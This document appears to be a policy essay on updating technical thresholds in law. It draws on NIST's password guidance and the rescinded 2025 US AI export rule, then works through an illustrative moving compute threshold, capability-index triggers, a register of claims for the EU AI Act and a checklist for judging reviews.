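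NIST's estimate of password strength started with old research on how predictable English text is. It gave a password 4 bits of randomness for the first character and 2 for each of the next seven, so an eight-character password got 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the rules required capitals and symbols, the password got 6 more bits, making it 64 times as hard to guess by this estimate. But many people meet such a rule by typing something like "Password1!", which attackers try early. NIST acknowledged in the guidance that it had little data on the passwords people choose.

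In December 2009 hackers stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, and researchers could finally test the estimate against a very large sample. The estimate proved a poor guide to how many guesses an attacker needed. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published a study of more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords regularly. If the researchers knew an earlier password, they could work out a later one within seconds for 41% of accounts, because people tended to make small, predictable changes.

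NIST revised the guidance in 2011 and 2013 but kept the estimate. In June 2017 it reversed its advice, telling organisations not to require particular kinds of characters, not to make users change passwords without evidence that they had been stolen, and to reject passwords on lists of common or stolen ones. The reversal came 14 years after Burr's draft and about seven years after the main contrary evidence. Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done.

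NIST could make this change without a vote in Congress, and one of its offices was clearly responsible for the text. Even so, it kept the claim through two revisions before dropping it, which suggests that scheduled revisions should include a specific check of the evidence behind each important figure. The organisations that had adopted the old advice took even longer to change. The payment card industry's security standard required a new password every 90 days until 2022, when a new version offered an alternative. An office that corrects its guidance should therefore tell the bodies that have copied it.

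### A control tied to the best open model

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips that also restricted, for the first time, exports of model weights. The weight restrictions covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The department reasoned that restricting a model achieves little if foreign buyers can download a better one for free.

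The limit would therefore have moved without any amendment. Whenever a developer released a stronger open model, the weaker closed models would no longer have needed a licence. The 10^26 figure was a fixed minimum.

To apply the exemption, someone has to decide which open model is the most powerful, and the answer can depend on the measure. DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 a week after the rule came out. Meta had used more than ten times as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B as DeepSeek had used to pre-train R1, yet R1 was better at mathematics and programming, so compute and reasoning tests would have ranked the two models differently. Foreign developers could also have loosened the American controls by publishing a strong model. This would often have been right, since the capability would already be public, but American officials would no longer have controlled the timing.

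Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that faced limits on buying chips. Neither objection was about the link to open models, which the department had not yet had reason to use.

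## A worked example of drafting and running an updatable rule

The clause below is an illustration that no legislature has considered. It assumes that lawmakers want to watch the leading developers rather than every model above a fixed level of danger. The example has to assume a purpose because the purpose determines whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time.

1. *Purpose.* This section identifies the general-purpose AI models trained with the most compute, so that the Agency can examine them first. It creates no presumption that other models are safe.
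2. *Starting figure.* From 1 January 2027, a developer must notify the Agency of every general-purpose model it trains with at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and must report the model's training compute.
3. *Formula.* For each later year, the threshold is one tenth of the largest training compute of any model released by the previous 30 September, rounded to one significant figure. No yearly change may exceed a factor of ten.
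4. *Owner and deadline.* The Director of the Agency must publish the new threshold by 31 October.
5. *Evidence.* The Director must also publish the calculation, its margin of error, the number of models above the old and new thresholds, and a list of models below the threshold that perform as well as models above it.
6. *Notice.* The new threshold applies from 1 January. A lower threshold does not apply to training that began before the Director published it.
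7. *Inaction.* If the Director misses the deadline, the national audit office must calculate and publish the threshold by 30 November from the same records.

### Why the clause has these parts

Later reviewers can use the purpose to decide whether to raise or lower the figure. The starting figure is one tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Crossing it only triggers a notification, so a developer included by mistake faces little burden.

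The threshold will normally only rise, because the size of the largest training run to date cannot decrease. A rise frees developers from a duty, so two months' notice is enough. The threshold would fall only if the Director corrected an overestimate, and the exemption for training already under way exists for that case.

Legislators are often reluctant to let an agency change a definition. Committee amendments to California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators may find the illustrative clause easier to accept because the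 Director only does arithmetic. In a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, which would leave officials more discretion.

If the Director does nothing, the audit office takes over. This is better than keeping the old figure, which would reward delay, or letting the duty lapse, which would give developers a reason to encourage delay.

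### Replaying the formula on 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. The counts below leave out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, and add Grok 4 and GPT-5, for which Epoch AI published estimates later. For simplicity, each year's threshold is based on the largest training run of any model released by the end of that year.

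| Year | Largest known run so far (FLOP) | One tenth of it | New models at or above one tenth | At or above 10^25 | At or above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | At least 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | At least 19 | 17 | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | At least 6 | At least 13 | 3, one of them doubtful |
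| 2026 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The 19 models for 2024 are the 17 above 10^25 plus two between the thresholds. These two are Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and Llama 3-70B, at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24. There are probably others, since Epoch AI's list does not cover that range.

The six models for 2025 are Grok 4, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26), Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25), GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) and Claude Sonnet 4, which is exactly at the rule's threshold of 5.0 × 10^25. The fixed threshold of 10^25 also covers Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which used 1.1 × 10^25, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. The fixed threshold of 10^26 covered no models for two years.

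The moving threshold drops smaller models once somebody trains a much larger one, but it may not produce a steady workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected medians of 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% range of 7 to 25 for 2025. For 2023, the paper counted 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

Under the clause's own timetable, the threshold would have risen later than it appears to in the table. The 2025 threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, based on models released by September 2024. Developers of all 13 models above 10^25 would have had to notify the Agency that year. The tenfold rise would have taken effect in January 2026, because the clause changes the figure only once a year.

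### Uncertain and undisclosed figures

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, gives a 90% range for each estimate. The range is a factor of 3 either way for estimates marked "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative".

Suppose the estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of 3. If the true figure is 1.5 × 10^27, one tenth of it is 1.5 × 10^26, and at most three of the six models remain covered. If the true figure is 1.7 × 10^26, Grok 3 becomes the largest run, and one tenth of its compute still rounds to 5 × 10^25. Underestimating the largest run therefore matters more here than overestimating it. The formula also always picks the highest estimate, and when there are many noisy estimates, the highest is more likely than the rest to be too high.

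The effect on a single model depends on where the threshold lies. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it probably meets the moving threshold of 5 × 10^25 but may not reach an American threshold of 10^26. According to a note by Ethan Mollick quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost tens of millions of dollars to train. That puts it below the American threshold, but Epoch AI's resulting range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP leaves open whether it reached the moving one.

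Missing figures are a growing problem. Epoch AI had a numerical estimate for all four of the 2023 models above 10^25, but lacked one for three of the 17 from 2024 and five of the 13 from 2025. If those five were all large enough, the moving threshold would have covered 11 models in 2025 instead of six.

For 2026 the public data is no longer good enough for the formula. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026, and the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. Public estimates still give a threshold only a fifth as high. If the formula used public estimates, a company with the largest model could keep smaller rivals under the duty by publishing nothing. The illustrative clause therefore relies on figures that developers must report to the Agency, and the Agency needs staff who can check them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement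 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU's enforcement powers were about to begin.

### The same exercise with a capability trigger

Lawmakers could instead cover any model that scores within five points of the best score so far on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. (Five points is an arbitrary choice, equal to a little over four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.) When GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, the threshold would have become 145.00. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September with a score of 146.93, would have been covered, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released the same day with 144.99, would have fallen 0.01 points short.

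| Year | New models within five points of the best so far | New models at or above GPT-4's original score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from GPT-4's release | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 24 |
| 2025 | 26 | Every model listed |
| 2026, to 13 August | 15 | Every model listed |

These counts are not directly comparable with the compute counts, because the index lists versions separately, so Gemini 2.5 Pro appears three times in 2025. The capability trigger also covers different models. Of the six that the compute formula covers in 2025, it drops Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. It adds DeepSeek-R1, whose pre-training took a third of 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks are probably also below 10^25.

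Some of these results depend on details that a drafter could easily overlook. GPT-4.5 misses the threshold by 0.04 points. Grok 3 would have qualified on its February launch date, but it misses because the index dates it to April 2025, after a stronger Gemini model had raised the threshold. Grok 3's 90% range runs from 136.4 to 140.3, nearly as wide as the five-point margin. A workable clause would have to define the release date and specify how to treat a model whose range crosses the threshold.

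The capability trigger's main advantage is that it still works in 2026, because outsiders can test a released model without knowing how much compute it took. From late April to mid-August, only models from OpenAI and Anthropic qualified. Moonshot's Kimi K3 missed by 0.15 points in July, although it scored higher than any model available before March. That result is reasonable for a rule meant to watch the leaders but bad for one meant to find dangerous models.

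A fixed capability threshold has the opposite fault. One set in 2023 at GPT-4's original score would have covered every new model on the index from 2025 onwards.

A developer cannot know a model's score before training it, so a capability trigger suits duties that begin at release, while a compute trigger suits early notification. Whoever maintains an index can change it, so a law that relies on an index should name the version and require an official to approve any new version.

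### A register of technical claims

The regulator can keep a public register alongside the law, with one entry for each technical claim the law depends on. Officials can update an entry without amending the law. The two entries below are for the EU AI Act. The tests, checkers and dates are suggestions, not existing duties.

| Field | Compute threshold, Article 51(2) | Marking duty, Article 50(2) |
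|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP picks out the most advanced models | Software can still detect providers' marks after common alterations |
| Source | Research on scaling laws; the Commission's 2024 explanation of the figure | Watermarking research; the 2026 code of practice |
| Date of the evidence | 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model | 2023 for unedited texts of 200 tokens; image tests from 2024 and 2025 |
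| Result that would overturn it | A model below 10^25 scores within five points of the best, or more than 20 new models in a year exceed 10^25 | In independent tests of three providers' systems, detectors miss over a fifth of marked items after compression, cropping or light editing |
| Who checks | A named unit of the AI Office, with written comments from the Scientific Panel | The AI Office, with an outside laboratory that has access to the detectors |
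| When | Every January, and within 60 days of an overturning result | Every August, and whenever a large provider changes its method |
| Status in December 2026 | Overturned in January 2025 by DeepSeek-R1 | Untested in this form |

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), so August is a natural month for its yearly check.

The most useful field records the result that would overturn the claim, because officials have to fill it in before they know what the next tests will find. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 when the best model scored 142.7, so a check would have been due under the compute entry almost two years ago. When an entry is overturned, the law stays the same but a named official has to respond, and the response could be that the threshold is still a useful first filter.

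Regulators can use the structure of Epoch AI's database to record the evidence behind a compute figure. Its fields, which DataHub lists, include lower and upper bounds, the estimation method, explanatory notes and the date of the last change. Keeping old versions also matters because the count for a given date can change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites an Epoch AI count of 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, but sorting the mid-2025 list by release date gives 21 for the same date.

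### How updating fails, and the signs

A review can repeat the old text under a new date. The quickest check is to compare the newest evidence cited in the two versions. If the later one cites nothing new, the reviewers probably did not look for new evidence. A busy legislative process can also hide a lack of change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the EU's 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That criticism is too harsh on the amendment as a whole, which added a new ban, but it is fair for the provisions that lawmakers only postponed.

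Developers can game a formula by moving compute to where it does not count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company could reclassify part of a final run as an experiment. Signs of this would be reported totals that bunch just below the threshold, or that stay flat while research spending grows. The one-tenth formula has another weakness, because a company that trains one enormous model raises the threshold for all models, including its own mid-sized ones.

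A threshold can also move too often. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version that regulators would reset every three months. In 2025 it would have jumped from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 on 1 April, after the release of Grok 3. Large training runs take about 100 days, according to Epoch AI, so many would start under one threshold and finish under another. If developers whose runs spanned a reset began requesting exemptions, that would be an early sign that the threshold was moving too often.

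Capture of the reviewers is harder to see. Signs include a series of changes that all favour the same companies, or a review whose evidence comes mostly from the firms it covers. Independent bodies can have industry ties too. OpenAI, for example, paid for much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created. Epoch AI's figures may still be right, but an agency that relies on them should disclose such ties and check a sample of the figures itself.

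When firms withhold data, a larger share of models has no figure, and the largest published figure stops changing. Both have happened since 2024. The Commission can now fine general-purpose model providers that refuse its requests for information, so the remaining obstacle in the EU is more a shortage of staff than a lack of legal power.

A court may decide that the legislature delegated too much. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on sea border patrols because it settled essential questions that only the legislature could decide. American courts are more lenient. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a telecommunications fund whose fees a federal agency sets with help from a private company, partly because the agency makes the final decision. A law that automatically adopted a private index would be more open to challenge. The risk is greater when the law's purpose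 is vague, nothing limits how far the figure can move, and nobody in government approves it. The illustrative clause limits each change to a factor of ten partly to reduce this risk.

### Regulators that publish their evidence or schedule a retest

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to re-examine every food additive that the EU had approved before 2009, under a published timetable. In 2016 it found no clear danger in titanium dioxide, a white colouring, but listed the studies still missing. After new studies appeared, it concluded in 2021 that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it in food the next year. A register of claims should work in much the same way, by listing the missing evidence and revising the verdict when that evidence arrives.

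In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years. The agency publishes a long assessment of the science, and an independent committee comments on it in public. The agency has often missed the deadline, but the delays are publicly visible, and campaigners have repeatedly sued to force a review.

There is a partial example for AI. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). The one by Erben and colleagues covers how to measure and verify training compute and how to update the threshold. Anyone can therefore examine the evidence, but no official had to respond to it by a set date, and the threshold has not changed.

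### A checklist for judging a review

California's first yearly report on the definitions in SB 53, due in four weeks, must take account of recent technology and scientific literature, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A review can be real even if it leaves the figure alone, and a new figure does not prove that anyone checked the old one. These questions help to tell:

- Did the reviewers state the claim precisely, and say in advance what result would change their minds?
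- When did researchers test the newest models that the review cites? The publication date is not enough.
- Which models did the rule cover since the last review, and which comparable ones did it miss?
- Did the reviewers test the proxy as well as the number?
- Could an outsider repeat the calculation from the published data?
- How many figures were missing, and would the conclusion survive if they were high or low?
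- Who paid the reviewers, who lobbied them, and did they answer the strongest objection?
- Did someone with the power to change the rule, or to propose a change, reply by a fixed date and give reasons?
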